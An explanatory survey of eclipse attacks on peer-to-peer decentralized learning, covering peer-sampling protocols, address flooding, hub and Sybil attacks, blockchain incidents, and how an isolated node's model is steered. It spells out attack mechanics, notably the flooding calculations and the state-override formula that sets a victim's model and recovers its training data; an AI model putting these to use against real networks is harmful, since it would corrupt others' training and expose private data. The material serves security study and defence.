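# Eclipse attacks on peer-to-peer decentralized learning, and neighbour selection as a defence

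## How nodes train a model together and find their neighbours

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, keeps its own data, trains its own copy of the model, and exchanges copies directly with a few other nodes, called its neighbours. In an eclipse attack, an adversary replaces all of a node's neighbours with machines it controls, so the node no longer receives models from any honest peer.

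The better-known alternative is federated learning, in which nodes also keep their data local but send every update to a server, which averages them. The server is convenient, as Mathieu, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stream Learning*, but it is also a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Without a server, no single party knows who is taking part, so each node has to find out for itself whom to talk to. Eclipse attacks exploit this step.

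### One round of gossip learning

Gossip learning is the form of decentralized learning in which each node repeatedly averages its model with those of a few peers and then trains on its own data. A model here is just a long list of numbers, its parameters. In each round, node i receives its neighbours' models, takes a weighted average of them and its own, and then takes a gradient step, meaning a small adjustment in the direction that most reduces the error on its own data. In slightly different symbols, Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *GRANITE*, write the averaging and the gradient step as:

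yᵢ = wᵢᵢ xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

xᵢ(next) = yᵢ − η ∇Lᵢ(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is node i's current model, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. The mixing weight wᵢⱼ is how much node j's model counts in node i's average. Lᵢ is the loss, or error, on node i's data, and η is the learning rate, or step size. Theoretical analyses usually assume that the weights are non-negative and symmetric, and that they sum to 1 for every receiver and every sender. Summing to 1 for each receiver makes yᵢ a weighted average, and summing to 1 for each sender gives every node the same total influence, so averaging does not change the mean model of the whole network.

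Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, are all neighbours of one another, and each model is a single number. Each node gives weight ½ to its own model and ¼ to each of the others. Each node has a value a that best fits its data, and its loss is ½(x − a)², where x is its model, so the gradient is x − a. The learning rate is 0.1.

| Node | Model at the start | After averaging | Value its own data favour | After the gradient step |
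|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.25 |
| C | 12 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.65 |

For example, node A's average is ½·2 + ¼·4 + ¼·12 = 5, and its gradient step then gives 5 − 0.1·(5 − 0) = 4.5. Averaging shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest model from 10 to 2.5, and local training widens it to 3.15 because the three datasets differ. The mean of the three models moves from 6 to 5.8, closer to 4, the value that best fits all the data together, without any node seeing another node's data.

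Systems differ in when nodes train and how they merge models. In *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023), nodes train first and then average, giving every received model the same weight as their own. In Mathieu and colleagues' version, a node merges one incoming model at a time and trains after the merge.

### Dishonest nodes

A Byzantine node is controlled by the adversary and may deviate from the protocol in any way. The global Byzantine fraction, f, is the share of such nodes in the whole network. A node's local Byzantine fraction is their share among the peers it interacts with, which can be very different from f.

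A Byzantine node's most direct attack is model poisoning, which means sending a manipulated model to damage or steer the recipient's. If C in the example sends 1,000 to A and −1,000 to B, A's average becomes 252 and B's becomes −247.5. One message to each node ruins both models and pushes them far apart. The standard threat model allows a Byzantine node to send different models to different nodes. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) also let the adversary see every honest update and every choice of neighbour before acting.

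The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces plain averaging with a rule that discards or shrinks outlying models. In one example, MoNNA, described in Farhadkhani's doctoral thesis (2025), each node averages its model only with those nearest to it, so it would exclude a value of 1,000.

Attackers are harder to detect when local datasets differ in distribution from node to node, because honest models then differ too, and an honest node with unusual data starts to look like an attacker. Researchers usually create this condition by splitting a dataset according to a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter controls the skew. Every node gets nearly the same mix of classes when the parameter is 100, while at 0.1 most of a node's examples come from a few classes. Mathieu and colleagues note that at 0.1 many nodes in large networks miss some classes entirely.

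### Pushing and pulling

Links between nodes are directed. A link that carries a model from j to i is outgoing for j and incoming for i. A node's incoming links determine which other models affect its own, and its outgoing links determine which models it affects.

Nodes can exchange messages by pushing, where the sender chooses the recipient, or by pulling, where the recipient chooses which node to ask. The choice between pushing and pulling matters little when all nodes are honest. When some are Byzantine, it determines how often other nodes receive their messages, because a Byzantine node that pushes can ignore any limit on how many messages it sends.

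If 20 of a network's 100 nodes are Byzantine and each honest node pushes its model to 10 random others per round, an honest node can expect to receive about 8 honest models (79 × 10/99). But all 20 Byzantine nodes can push to every honest node in every round. About 70% of the models an honest node receives are then hostile, although only 20% of the nodes are. If each node instead pulls models from 10 random peers, it can expect about 2 of the 10 to be hostile. El Mrini and colleagues chose pulling for this reason in their method, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning.

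The number of Byzantine nodes in a random draw still varies by chance. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. With these figures, a node draws five or more hostile models out of ten in about one round in 38, so over thousands of rounds this happens to every node.

Pulling has a second advantage: every node that requests a model receives one. Random pushing leaves some nodes with no incoming model, even without an attacker. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant, 2026) reports an average of 14.1 such nodes out of 100 when each node pushed to three others, and 0.44 when each pushed to seven. Independent uniform choices should leave only about five in the first case, since (96/99)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.048, so part of the reported 14.1 probably comes from the implementation.

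The calculation in favour of pulling depends on the assumption, which El Mrini and colleagues state explicitly, that each node draws its contacts uniformly from the whole network. If an adversary has filled a node's contact list, the node can pull only from the adversary's machines.

### Fixed and changing graphs

Nodes and their links form a graph. The graph can be fixed, so that each node keeps the same neighbours throughout training, or it can change, often every round, so that nodes get new neighbours.

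If every node exchanged models with every other, the graph would hardly matter, but each node in a network of 1,000 would have to handle 999 models a round. Real systems use sparse graphs, and sparse fixed graphs mix slowly. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the influence of one node's data moves one hop per round and takes 500 rounds to reach the far side. If the nodes instead pair off at random each round, the number of models influenced by that data can double every round, so ten rounds may be nearly enough.

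Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, measure how slowly a graph mixes models by the inverse of its spectral gap, a number computed from the pattern of links. This inverse grows with the square of the number of nodes on a fixed ring, but with fresh random pairings it stays constant in expectation, however large the network. Their formulas imply that one round of full averaging in random pairs cuts the squared disagreement between models by about half. On a fixed ring of 100 nodes, where each node gives equal weight to its own model and those of its two neighbours, the slowest-shrinking pattern of disagreement takes about 260 rounds to shrink that much.

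Epidemic Learning turned this into a training method in 2023. In each round, every node sends its model to s random others, and each node averages the models it receives. De Vos and colleagues proved that, with n nodes, the initial phase before extra nodes give their full speedup lasts on the order of n³/s² rounds, compared with n³ for the best earlier methods. They also trained image classifiers on 96 nodes with very uneven data, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With seven contacts per round, random neighbours gave 66.1% to 66.6% accuracy, depending on the variant, and a fixed random graph gave 64.3%. The better variant matched the fixed graph's best accuracy in up to 1.7 times fewer rounds.

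Cox and colleagues did not see this gain. On the same dataset, with the same skew and again seven neighbours, they got 69.5% from a fixed graph and only 65.9% from Epidemic Learning. Their runs lasted 8,000 rounds on 100 nodes, compared with 3,000 rounds on 96 nodes in the earlier experiment. Changing neighbours may speed up training more reliably than it raises final accuracy, but two experiments are too few to settle it.

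By late 2026 the approach was being used to pretrain language models. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight replicas, each sending 6.25% of its parameters to four randomly chosen peers per round. Each replica sent about a seventh as many parameter values as in ordinary training, where all replicas synchronise at every step, and the final loss was 2.368, compared with 2.362 for ordinary training. In a smaller model, raising the number of replicas from 8 to 128 increased the loss from 3.19 to 3.23, while the loss with full synchronisation stayed at 3.17.

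All these experiments left out the problem of finding neighbours. In SPICE, all replicas follow one shared random permutation that determines which of them communicate. In the Epidemic Learning experiments, either a central coordinator drew the graph or every node knew all the others from the start. These arrangements are reasonable in a data centre or a laboratory, but in an open network of strangers a node needs some other source of random peers.

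### Where the addresses come from

Nodes find their neighbours through peer sampling, a protocol in which they swap addresses and refresh their views. A node's view is the short list of v peers that it currently knows and exchanges models with. A new node starts from a bootstrap set, the first addresses it receives when it joins. Ideally, after enough swaps, each view looks like a uniform random sample of the network.

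Cyclon, which Voulgaris, Gavidia and van Steen (2005), in *CYCLON*, designed for peer-to-peer networks in general, is the classic example. Views typically hold 20, 50 or 100 addresses, each with an age. At regular intervals a node P does the following:

1. It adds one to the age of every entry in its view, then picks the oldest entry, say Q, and a few others at random.
2. It replaces Q's entry in that selection with a fresh entry for itself, and sends the selection to Q.
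3. Q sends back a few random entries from its own view.
4. Both nodes drop duplicates and entries for themselves, and store the rest, first in empty slots and then in place of the entries they sent away.

After the exchange, Q's view contains P and P's view no longer contains Q, so the link between them has changed direction. Each node adds one new pointer to itself per period, and old pointers disappear at about the same rate, which keeps any honest node from appearing in many more views than the rest. In a simulation of 100,000 nodes with views of 20, about 80% of nodes appeared in 19 to 21 views. When nodes picked their exchange partner at random instead of by age, only 36% did.

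For a long time it was unclear how quickly such swapping produces random views. *PEERSWAP* (Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) answers this for its own protocol, in which two neighbours trade their entire neighbour lists. The graph keeps its shape, and the two nodes change places on it. On a well-connected graph, each node's neighbours become close to a uniform sample in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of nodes. Until then, a view still reflects where the node started, so a bad bootstrap set can do harm even if every node behaves correctly afterwards.

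Both protocols assume that every node follows the rules. Cyclon copes well with nodes that crash or leave, but it has no defence against nodes that lie. Its nodes pass on other nodes' addresses by design, and P stores the entries it receives from Q even though it cannot check that they were drawn at random from Q's view, or were ever in it. PeerSwap's proofs cover only nodes that stay online and follow the rules, and a PeerSwap node overwrites its whole neighbour list with whatever its partner sends.

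*SecureCyclon* (Antonov and Voulgaris, 2023) showed in simulation that a small share of malicious nodes is enough to exploit this. One network had 1,000 nodes with views of 20, and 20 of the nodes (2%) were malicious. The other had 10,000 nodes with views of 50, and 50 of the nodes (0.5%) were malicious. The malicious nodes behaved correctly for 50 cycles, then kept swapping at the normal rate but offered only one another's addresses. Within a small number of further cycles, all the honest nodes' links in both networks led to malicious nodes. Each bad swap replaces honest addresses in a view with malicious ones, which makes the next partner more likely to be malicious too.

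These simulations covered only the network and did not train a model. But a node that pulls ten models from a view in that condition gets ten hostile ones, however small f is.

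## What counts as an eclipse attack and how one is carried out

Bitcoin Optech's *Eclipse attacks*, a reference page for Bitcoin developers, defines an eclipse attack as one in which the victim has at least one malicious peer and no honest peers.

An eclipse differs from a plain loss of connection because it requires a malicious peer. A node that receives no models, as sometimes happens under random pushing, can tell that it is isolated and continues training on its own data. An eclipsed node keeps receiving models at the usual rate. In some blockchains, a node can still notice the attack because blocks should arrive with a certain frequency and content. Antonov and Voulgaris give the example of Cardano, where a node that detects an eclipse leaves the network and rejoins. A node in gossip learning has no such public schedule to check its incoming models against.

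In gossip learning, the definition applies round by round. Let Iᵢ(t) be the set of nodes whose models node i receives in round t. Node i is eclipsed in round t if Iᵢ(t) is not empty and all its members are Byzantine, that is, if node i's local Byzantine fraction is 1.

This definition concerns only what the victim receives. An attacker can also take over the victim's outgoing links, so that no honest node receives its model and its data no longer contribute to anyone else's training. When nodes pull models from their neighbours, an attacker can control what the victim receives by filling its view with Byzantine addresses. When nodes push models, filling the view controls where the victim's model goes, and the attacker has to remove the victim's address from honest nodes' views to control what it receives. A complete eclipse covers both directions, but controlling the incoming links is enough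 to control what the victim learns from others.

### Weaker forms of isolation

In Bitcoin, a single honest peer can undo an eclipse by passing on the chain of blocks with the most computing work behind it, because the victim can check that work. A node that averages models has no such check, and one honest model among twenty has little influence on the average. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage with only a majority of the node's view. Belal and colleagues note that no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result once more than half of the participants are Byzantine. A node with 11 hostile neighbours out of 20 is in much the same position within its view.

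An eclipse can also be brief. On a fixed graph, a surrounded node stays surrounded until training ends, but if views change every round, it may be back among honest peers a round later. Belal and colleagues argue that even one bad round matters because the victim passes what it has absorbed to its neighbours. The peer-sampling protocols they examined came from systems for spreading messages, where a message only has to arrive eventually. These protocols limit the average Byzantine share of a view over many rounds, but the share in a single round can be much higher.

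Finally, an attacker can cut off a group of honest nodes together, without filling any of their views, by disconnecting the honest subgraph (the honest nodes and the links among them). Li, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*, give an example of a seven-node graph in which corrupting two well-placed nodes splits the other five into groups of at most two, although a different seven-node graph survives the loss of any two. A node in one of these pairs is not eclipsed by the strict definition, because it has an honest neighbour, but everything it learns from outside the pair comes through the adversary.

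Li and colleagues studied this mainly for blockchains in which a committee has to agree on each block. Random graphs with eight connections per node, as in Bitcoin, were not robust against an adversary that chose which nodes to corrupt by their position. Networks of up to 5,000 nodes were much more robust with 15 or more connections per node. They use "eclipsing" differently, to describe a corrupted node that receives a message and does not forward it.

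### Hub attacks, Sybil attacks and poisoning

A hub attack targets the whole network. The adversary gets its nodes into as many views as possible, and they become the hubs through which most traffic passes. Antonov and Voulgaris reserve the term "eclipse attack" for an adversary that picks particular victims, although a hub attack that succeeds completely also eclipses everyone. The hub attacker can also withdraw all its nodes at once, which leaves honest nodes whose views contained only those nodes with no working addresses. The network then breaks into single nodes, and the operators have to rebuild it from scratch.

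In a network with 800 honest nodes, each with a view of 20 slots, an attacker must capture all 16,000 slots for a complete hub attack but only 20 to eclipse one node.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker creates many identities that look independent, and can then use those nodes for an eclipse. The two attacks are easy to confuse because an attacker with unlimited identities can fill any view, but an eclipse does not require false identities. *Eclipse Attacks on Overlay Networks* (Singh, Ngan and colleagues, 2006) points out that a small number of nodes with legitimate, certified identities can carry one out by lying about which other nodes they know. Stopping Sybil attacks therefore limits how many nodes the adversary has, but not how many views those nodes get into.

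In the averaging step yᵢ = wᵢᵢ xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, an eclipse attack changes which nodes j appear in the sum, whereas model poisoning changes some of the models xⱼ. In practice the same adversary usually does both, because it has to send its victim some model.

### A poisoning attack that tries to isolate users

*User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case of an eclipse attack, which aims to suppress honest users' influence without altering the network's links. The malicious users are authorised participants. They see only the models that their neighbours already send them, so they intercept nothing and encryption does not stop them.

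A malicious user proceeds as follows:

1. It collects its neighbours' models and builds a graph in which each model is a point and the links represent relations among the models.
2. A graph neural network, a kind of network that repeatedly passes information along links, turns each model into a short summary that also reflects the models around it.
3. A second network tries to rebuild the graph from these summaries. Normally one would train it to make as few errors as possible. Here the attacker trains it to make as many as possible, which produces a false picture of how the honest models relate.
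4. The attacker extracts features of the honest models using the true graph, recombines them using the false one, and sends the result to its neighbours.

The attacker also tries to keep the crafted model within two limits that honest users might check. One is on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two models, and the other is on the ordinary distance between them. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows both limits.

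Li and colleagues tested the attack with 40 honest users and 5 or 10 malicious ones over 50 rounds. The users trained support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier, on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The users formed either a ring, with two neighbours each, or a grid. On the ring, average training loss rose as follows:

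| Dataset | No attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.3 | not stated |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| SVHN | 8 | 11 | 31 |

The 49.5% loss of test accuracy reported in the abstract is the difference between accuracy under the new attack and accuracy under an older poisoning attack on SVHN, not the drop from a network without attackers. Compared with another attack, which adds random noise to models, the difference was 28.8%. With 100 honest and 20 malicious users, the new attack's advantage over these two attacks ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%. In a test on a ring with five honest and five malicious users, its crafted models also stayed closer to honest ones than the other attacks' models did.

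By the definition above, this is poisoning. The victim still receives honest models, and under the paper's averaging rule their weights depend only on the links and on how much data each user holds. A crafted model can therefore shift the average but cannot lower another model's weight, although Li and colleagues describe honest users as losing weight in the aggregation. If the victim could identify and discard the malicious models, it would still have other users' honest models to learn from, whereas an eclipsed node would have only its own model.

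But the ring complicates this classification. Any two malicious users who are not next to each other cut a ring in two. If 10 malicious users sit at random positions among 40 honest ones, the honest users fall into about eight stretches of about five users each, and on average one or two honest users have malicious users on both sides. So some honest users on the ring may be literally eclipsed, and most are in cut-off groups, whatever models the attackers send. This probably contributes to the difference between the two layouts. With 10 attackers, accuracy on the ring was 21.3% lower than on the grid for MNIST, 5.7% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11.7% lower for SVHN. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the ring's lack of alternative paths, which is nearly the same explanation. The comparison with the rival attacks avoids this problem because they ran on the same layouts.

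### Origins in overlay networks

The eclipse attack is much older than decentralized learning. It comes from research on overlay networks, in which computers on the internet form their own network by keeping lists of one another's addresses. File-sharing systems such as Gnutella worked this way.

*Defending against Eclipse attacks on overlay networks* (Singh, Castro and colleagues, 2004) explains why an attacker's share of the links tends to grow. Suppose a node looks for a new neighbour by a random walk of l steps, each going from the current node to one of its neighbours. If the walk reaches a malicious node, that node returns another malicious node as the new neighbour. When a fraction f of the nodes is malicious, the chance of this is at least 1 − (1 − f)ˡ, or 67% for f = 0.2 and l = 5. Once the malicious node is in the neighbour list, the next walk is more likely to reach a malicious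 node.

The 2006 paper tested the attack on Pastry, an overlay with stricter rules. Each Pastry node has a random identifier, and most places in its neighbour table accept only nodes whose identifiers begin with certain digits, so a malicious node fits in only some of them. With 20% of the nodes malicious, over 70% of the entries in honest nodes' tables still pointed to malicious nodes in a network of 1,000, and over 80% did in a network of 5,000. Nodes use the top row of the table most often when they send messages. The rules on identifiers are loosest in that row, and the share of malicious entries there approached 100% in networks of 10,000 or more.

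The paper's defence starts from the observation that an attacker who appears in too many neighbour lists must have an unusually high number of incoming links. (In this context, an incoming link to a node means that another node lists it as a neighbour.) Suppose the network has N nodes, each honest node lists v neighbours, and no node may appear in more than v lists. The malicious nodes can then appear in at most N·f·v places, and the honest nodes' lists contain N·(1 − f)·v places in total. The malicious share of those places is therefore at most

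N·f·v / (N·(1 − f)·v) = f/(1 − f).

For f = 0.2 this gives 25%, and the simulated share was 24%. The limit has to be strict, because the malicious share reached 48% when each node in a simulated network of 20,000 could have four times as many incoming links.

Nodes enforce the limit without a central authority by auditing one another. A node asks each neighbour for a list of the nodes that point to that neighbour, using an intermediary to hide its own identity. The neighbour fails the audit if the list is too long or omits the requesting node. A malicious node with too many incoming links has to leave some names out, and because the request is anonymous, it may omit the requesting node. In a simulation of 2,000 nodes, auditing reduced the malicious share from about 40% to below 25% within two hours, as long as no more than 10% of the nodes were replaced per hour.

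This defence suits hub attacks better than eclipses of chosen victims, because f/(1 − f) is an average over the whole network. With 1,000 nodes, f = 0.2 and v = 20, the malicious nodes may appear in 4,000 of the 16,000 places in honest nodes' neighbour lists. Spread evenly, that is 5 places in each list. But 4,000 places are also enough to fill the lists of 200 honest nodes completely, without any malicious node exceeding its limit. Audits also take time. Singh and colleagues used 24 challenges, two minutes apart, to judge a neighbour. A gossip learning node that changes neighbours every round may have replaced that neighbour long before the audit ends.

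### Attacks on Bitcoin, IPFS and Ethereum

Eclipse attacks became a practical concern with blockchains. Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015) showed in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin’s Peer-to-Peer Network* that an attacker could fill a Bitcoin node's stored list of addresses and wait for the node to restart. The node would then connect only to the attacker's machines. They estimated that a botnet of 4,600 machines would succeed with a probability of over 85% even in conditions unfavourable to the attacker, and 400 machines were enough against their own live nodes. An eclipsed node does not see the current chain of blocks, so the attacker can get it to accept payments that the rest of the network will never recognise.

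Bitcoin's developers adopted several of the proposed countermeasures, and Bitcoin Optech lists further ones up to 2024. For example, since 2020 a node can choose its peers according to their network operator, which makes it harder for one operator to supply them all. Still, it is hard to prevent eclipse attacks completely. *A Stealthier Partitioning Attack against Bitcoin Peer-to-Peer Network* describes EREBUS, an attack that worked despite the earlier patches. The attacker is a large network operator. Over a long period, it sends the victim addresses in other networks whose traffic passes through its own, until every connection the victim opens crosses the operator's network.

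*Total Eclipse of the Heart* (Prünster, Marsalek and Zefferer, 2020) describes an eclipse attack on the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer system for storing and sharing files. IPFS nodes score their connections by usefulness and drop the least useful when they have too many. Malicious nodes could raise their own scores so that the victim dropped its honest peers. The attack had about a 75% chance of fully eclipsing an average node on the public network in less than an hour. The researchers reported the flaw to the developers, who rewrote a vulnerable component in version 0.5. A later release made the attack require several orders of magnitude more resources, and version 0.7 stopped working with the old, vulnerable versions.

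Researchers disclosed an eclipse attack on Ethereum, another large blockchain, to its developers on 9 January 2018. Bitcoin Magazine reported that version 1.8.1 of Geth, the main Ethereum client, contained the fix. Later versions added protections, including a second source of peers, an official list compiled by a program that regularly queries nodes for the addresses of other nodes. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, nevertheless carried out the first complete eclipse of the nodes that handle transactions since Ethereum changed its consensus system in 2022. They did this on Sepolia, a public test network. Getting malicious nodes onto the official list took 28 internet addresses and 100 days.

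Shi and colleagues' attack also filled the free connection slots of honest nodes, so that few of them could accept the victim when it restarted. This raised the share of the victim's connection attempts that ended at malicious nodes from 45% to 95%. On the main network, over 80% of more than 2,000 public nodes had at most ten free slots. Singh, Castro and colleagues had warned in 2004 that malicious nodes could use up honest nodes' capacity for incoming links. Shi and colleagues disclosed their findings to Ethereum's security team and proposed immediate patches and longer-term changes to the protocol.

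Both the Bitcoin attack and the new Ethereum attack depend on the victim restarting, because nodes in these systems keep their connections for a long time. A gossip learning node that refreshes its view every round gives an attacker a new chance each time.

### Flooding a gossip learning network

Besides swapping addresses, a node can push its own address to a peer in its view (*AUPE*, 2026). Belal and colleagues describe most attack-resistant protocols with one general scheme, in which a node uses some rule to choose the v addresses of its next view from its current view, the addresses others have pushed to it and the addresses it has pulled from others. Flooding works on both the pushed and the pulled addresses.

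An example network has 300 nodes, of which 90 are Byzantine and 210 honest, so f = 0.3. The attack begins with unsolicited pushes. If each honest node pushes its address to one random peer per round, an honest node receives 0.7 honest addresses per round on average. Each Byzantine node ignores the one-push limit and pushes its address to all 210 honest nodes, so each honest node also receives 90 Byzantine addresses, more than 99% of the total. If an honest node fills its free slots with whatever has just arrived, nearly all of those slots will hold Byzantine addresses. The attack takes 18,900 short messages per round, each far smaller than a model.

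The pulled addresses look safer, because the node itself chooses which peer to ask. But when it happens to ask a Byzantine peer, the reply contains only Byzantine addresses. Suppose that a share h of the addresses in the average view is honest. The node reaches an honest peer with probability h, and a share h of the addresses in that peer's reply is honest. So the expected honest share of a pulled address list is h × h. If every node replaced its whole view with one such reply per round, h would fall like this:

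| Round | Honest share of the average view |
|---|---|
| Start | 70% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% |

If nodes replace only half of their view each time, the honest share takes seven rounds to fall below 5%. Honest nodes also keep pushing their own addresses, which slows the decline further, so attackers combine false replies with pushes. The pushes are not always necessary, since the simulated attack on Cyclon succeeded without any extra messages.

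The squaring comes from the third part of the process, in which honest nodes pass on the adversary's addresses. An honest node follows the protocol and answers requests truthfully from its own view, so if 51% of that view is Byzantine, about 51% of its answer is too. A node that receives many Byzantine addresses from a peer therefore cannot conclude that the peer is Byzantine. The adversary's addresses also reach nodes that no Byzantine node has contacted.

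If the Byzantine nodes flood everyone equally, they carry out a hub attack. To eclipse a chosen victim, they send most of their pushes to that one node. They need to know only the victim's address, but they also need enough identities to fill its view. A view holds each address once, so filling a view of 20 takes at least 20 Byzantine nodes, however large the network is. The number of identities an attacker can obtain is therefore important. Belal and colleagues have run flooding attacks on networks during model training.

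### The chance of complete isolation

A common way to estimate the risk is to treat the slots of a view as independent draws. If each slot is Byzantine with probability β, the local Byzantine fraction, then all v slots are Byzantine with probability βᵛ. For v = 20, the table gives this probability, the expected number of the 210 honest nodes eclipsed in a given round, and, in the last column, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 slots are Byzantine.

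| β | Chance that all 20 slots are Byzantine | Expected eclipsed nodes out of 210 | Chance of a Byzantine majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 in 100 billion | almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 0.0002 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.17 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 26 | over 99.9% |

Without flooding, β is about equal to f. At β = 0.3, the probability of a complete eclipse by chance is negligible. The true figure is even lower, about 7 in a trillion, because a view cannot contain the same node twice. If flooding raises β to 0.8, two or three of the 210 honest nodes are eclipsed in every round. The probability grows by a factor of more than 300 million, while β less than triples.

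Byzantine majorities, however, occur even when views are perfectly random. At β = 0.3, three or four of the 210 honest nodes have a view with a Byzantine majority in any given round, and each honest node averages about 17 such rounds per 1,000. Longer views make these majorities less frequent but require nodes to send more models.

Independence is a reasonable assumption if a node draws each address separately from the whole network, but in most gossip protocols addresses arrive in batches. Suppose a node builds its view of 20 from four replies of five addresses each, and 30% of the peers it asks are Byzantine. All four replies come from Byzantine peers with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which is enough to eclipse one or two of the 210 nodes per round. If the node takes its entire view from a single peer, as in PeerSwap, the probability is at least 30%. For the same β, the calculation that assumed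 independence gave 3.5 in 100 billion.

In the attack on Cyclon, 2% of the nodes were malicious and each view held 20 nodes. The formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10³⁴ that a view is entirely malicious under these conditions, yet every honest node's view ended up that way. β rose towards 1 once the attack began, so its value before an attack is a poor guide to the risk during it.

A node's view in each round also depends on its view in the previous one. A node whose view is entirely Byzantine can pull addresses only from Byzantine nodes, so its next view will also be entirely Byzantine unless an honest node pushes it an address that survives the flood. At β = 0.8, if each round were a fresh draw, a node would be eclipsed in about one round out of 87 and would recover immediately. If eclipsed nodes never recovered, half of all honest nodes would be eclipsed after 60 rounds. Real protocols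 lie between these two cases, depending on how much of the view they replace and where the new addresses come from.

The risk also differs from node to node. An adversary that concentrates on one victim can raise that node's local Byzantine fraction to 1 while the average over all 210 honest nodes rises by less than half a percentage point. Honest nodes that often exchange addresses end up with similar views, so when one is eclipsed, its neighbours are more likely to be isolated as well. An honest node may still have one or two honest neighbours, but those neighbours may have no honest contacts outside the group.

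## What isolation does to the victim's model and to the network

Once the adversary controls all of a node's neighbours, the damage depends on what those neighbours send. They can contribute nothing, either by sending nothing or by returning the victim's own model. They can also send old models that honest nodes produced earlier in training, or a model of the adversary's choosing.

### Where a surrounded node ends up

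A one-number model is enough to work out the result in each case. Let θ be the victim's model and c the value that best fits its own data, so that its loss is ½(θ − c)² and its gradient is θ − c. In the average, the victim gives weight w to its own model and 1 − w to its neighbours' models together. Its learning rate is η. If every neighbour sends the same model a in every round, one round of averaging followed by one gradient step gives:

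y = wθ + (1 − w)a

θ(next) = y − η(y − c) = (1 − η)wθ + (1 − η)(1 − w)a + ηc

The victim's model stops changing when θ(next) = θ, which happens at

θ* = [(1 − η)(1 − w)a + ηc] / [1 − (1 − η)w]

A node that averages its own model equally with four others has w = 0.2. With η = 0.1, this fixed point is about 0.88a + 0.12c. Each round cuts the victim's distance from the fixed point to 18% of what it was, so after three rounds the victim has covered more than 99% of the distance.

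If the neighbours echo the victim's model, a equals θ in every round and averaging changes nothing. Only the gradient step moves the model, by a tenth of the remaining distance to c each round, until it settles at c, the victim's own optimum. This is slower, taking about 22 rounds to cover 90% of the distance. Silent neighbours produce the same result if the victim gives its own model all the weight.

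If the attacker replays old models, the outcome depends on how it does so. If it records the network's average model once and sends that recording forever, the recording replaces a in the formula and the victim stays close to it. If it passes on honest models with a fixed delay, the victim follows the network at that delay, which stops mattering once the network has settled. Replay therefore does most harm when the recording dates from early in training, or when the data keep changing. It may also be hard to detect, since honest nodes produced every model the victim receives.

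In the earlier example with nodes A, B and C, the network's average model started at 6, C's data favoured 9, and all the data together favoured 4. If C is the victim, with w = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it settles as follows:

| What C's neighbours send | Where C settles |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or C's own model | 9 |
| A recording of the network's average at the start, 6 | 6.4 |
| A model of the attacker's choosing, −20 | −16.5 |
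| For comparison: honest models that have all reached 4 | 4.6 |

The 12% that the victim's own data contribute gives little protection, because the attacker can compensate by sending a value beyond its target. To bring C to exactly 0, it sends −1.25. The attacker does not need to know c, as long as it receives the victim's models and can adjust what it sends until they reach the target.

The attacker's share also depends on how much the victim trains between exchanges. With a learning rate of 0.01, the fixed point is 99% the attacker's model. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which makes a victim easier to move late in training. With ten gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1 between exchanges, the victim settles at 0.30a + 0.70c. However, such a node also learns less from honest neighbours. Real models have millions of parameters and no single optimum, so these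 percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

### Cancelling honest models

An attacker with just one connection to the victim can gain the same control if it knows what the victim's other neighbours are sending. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, call this the state-override attack. Suppose the victim takes a plain average of n models, including its own and the attacker's. The attacker adds up all the others to get a sum S, picks a target T, and sends

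nT − S

If the attacker sends nT − S, where n is the number of models being averaged, T is the attacker's target and S is the sum of the other models, the victim computes (S + nT − S)/n, which is T. Suppose the victim's own model is 4 and three honest neighbours send 5, 6 and 5. Then S = 20 and, counting the attacker's model, n = 5. The attacker sends −20 to set the victim's model to 0, or 5 × 100 − 20 = 480 to set it to 100. In the version of decentralized learning that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, nodes train first and average afterwards, so the victim ends the round with exactly the attacker's target, however many honest neighbours it has.

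To carry out the attack, the attacker must be connected to the victim and all of the victim's neighbours, so that it receives every model in the sum, and it must send its own model last. If the protocol makes everyone send at the same time, the attacker can use the models from the previous round instead. In a test on a small network, this approximation still gave the attacker at least 98.7% control of the victim's model, and nearly 100% towards the end of training, when models change little between rounds.

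Pasquini and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. Their attacker plants parameters that make the victim's next gradient reveal the examples it was computed from, then subtracts the planted model from the victim's next message to recover that gradient. In one demonstration, they reconstructed photographs from a training batch of 64. An attacker that can set a victim's model and receive the models it sends therefore also gets access to the victim's data.

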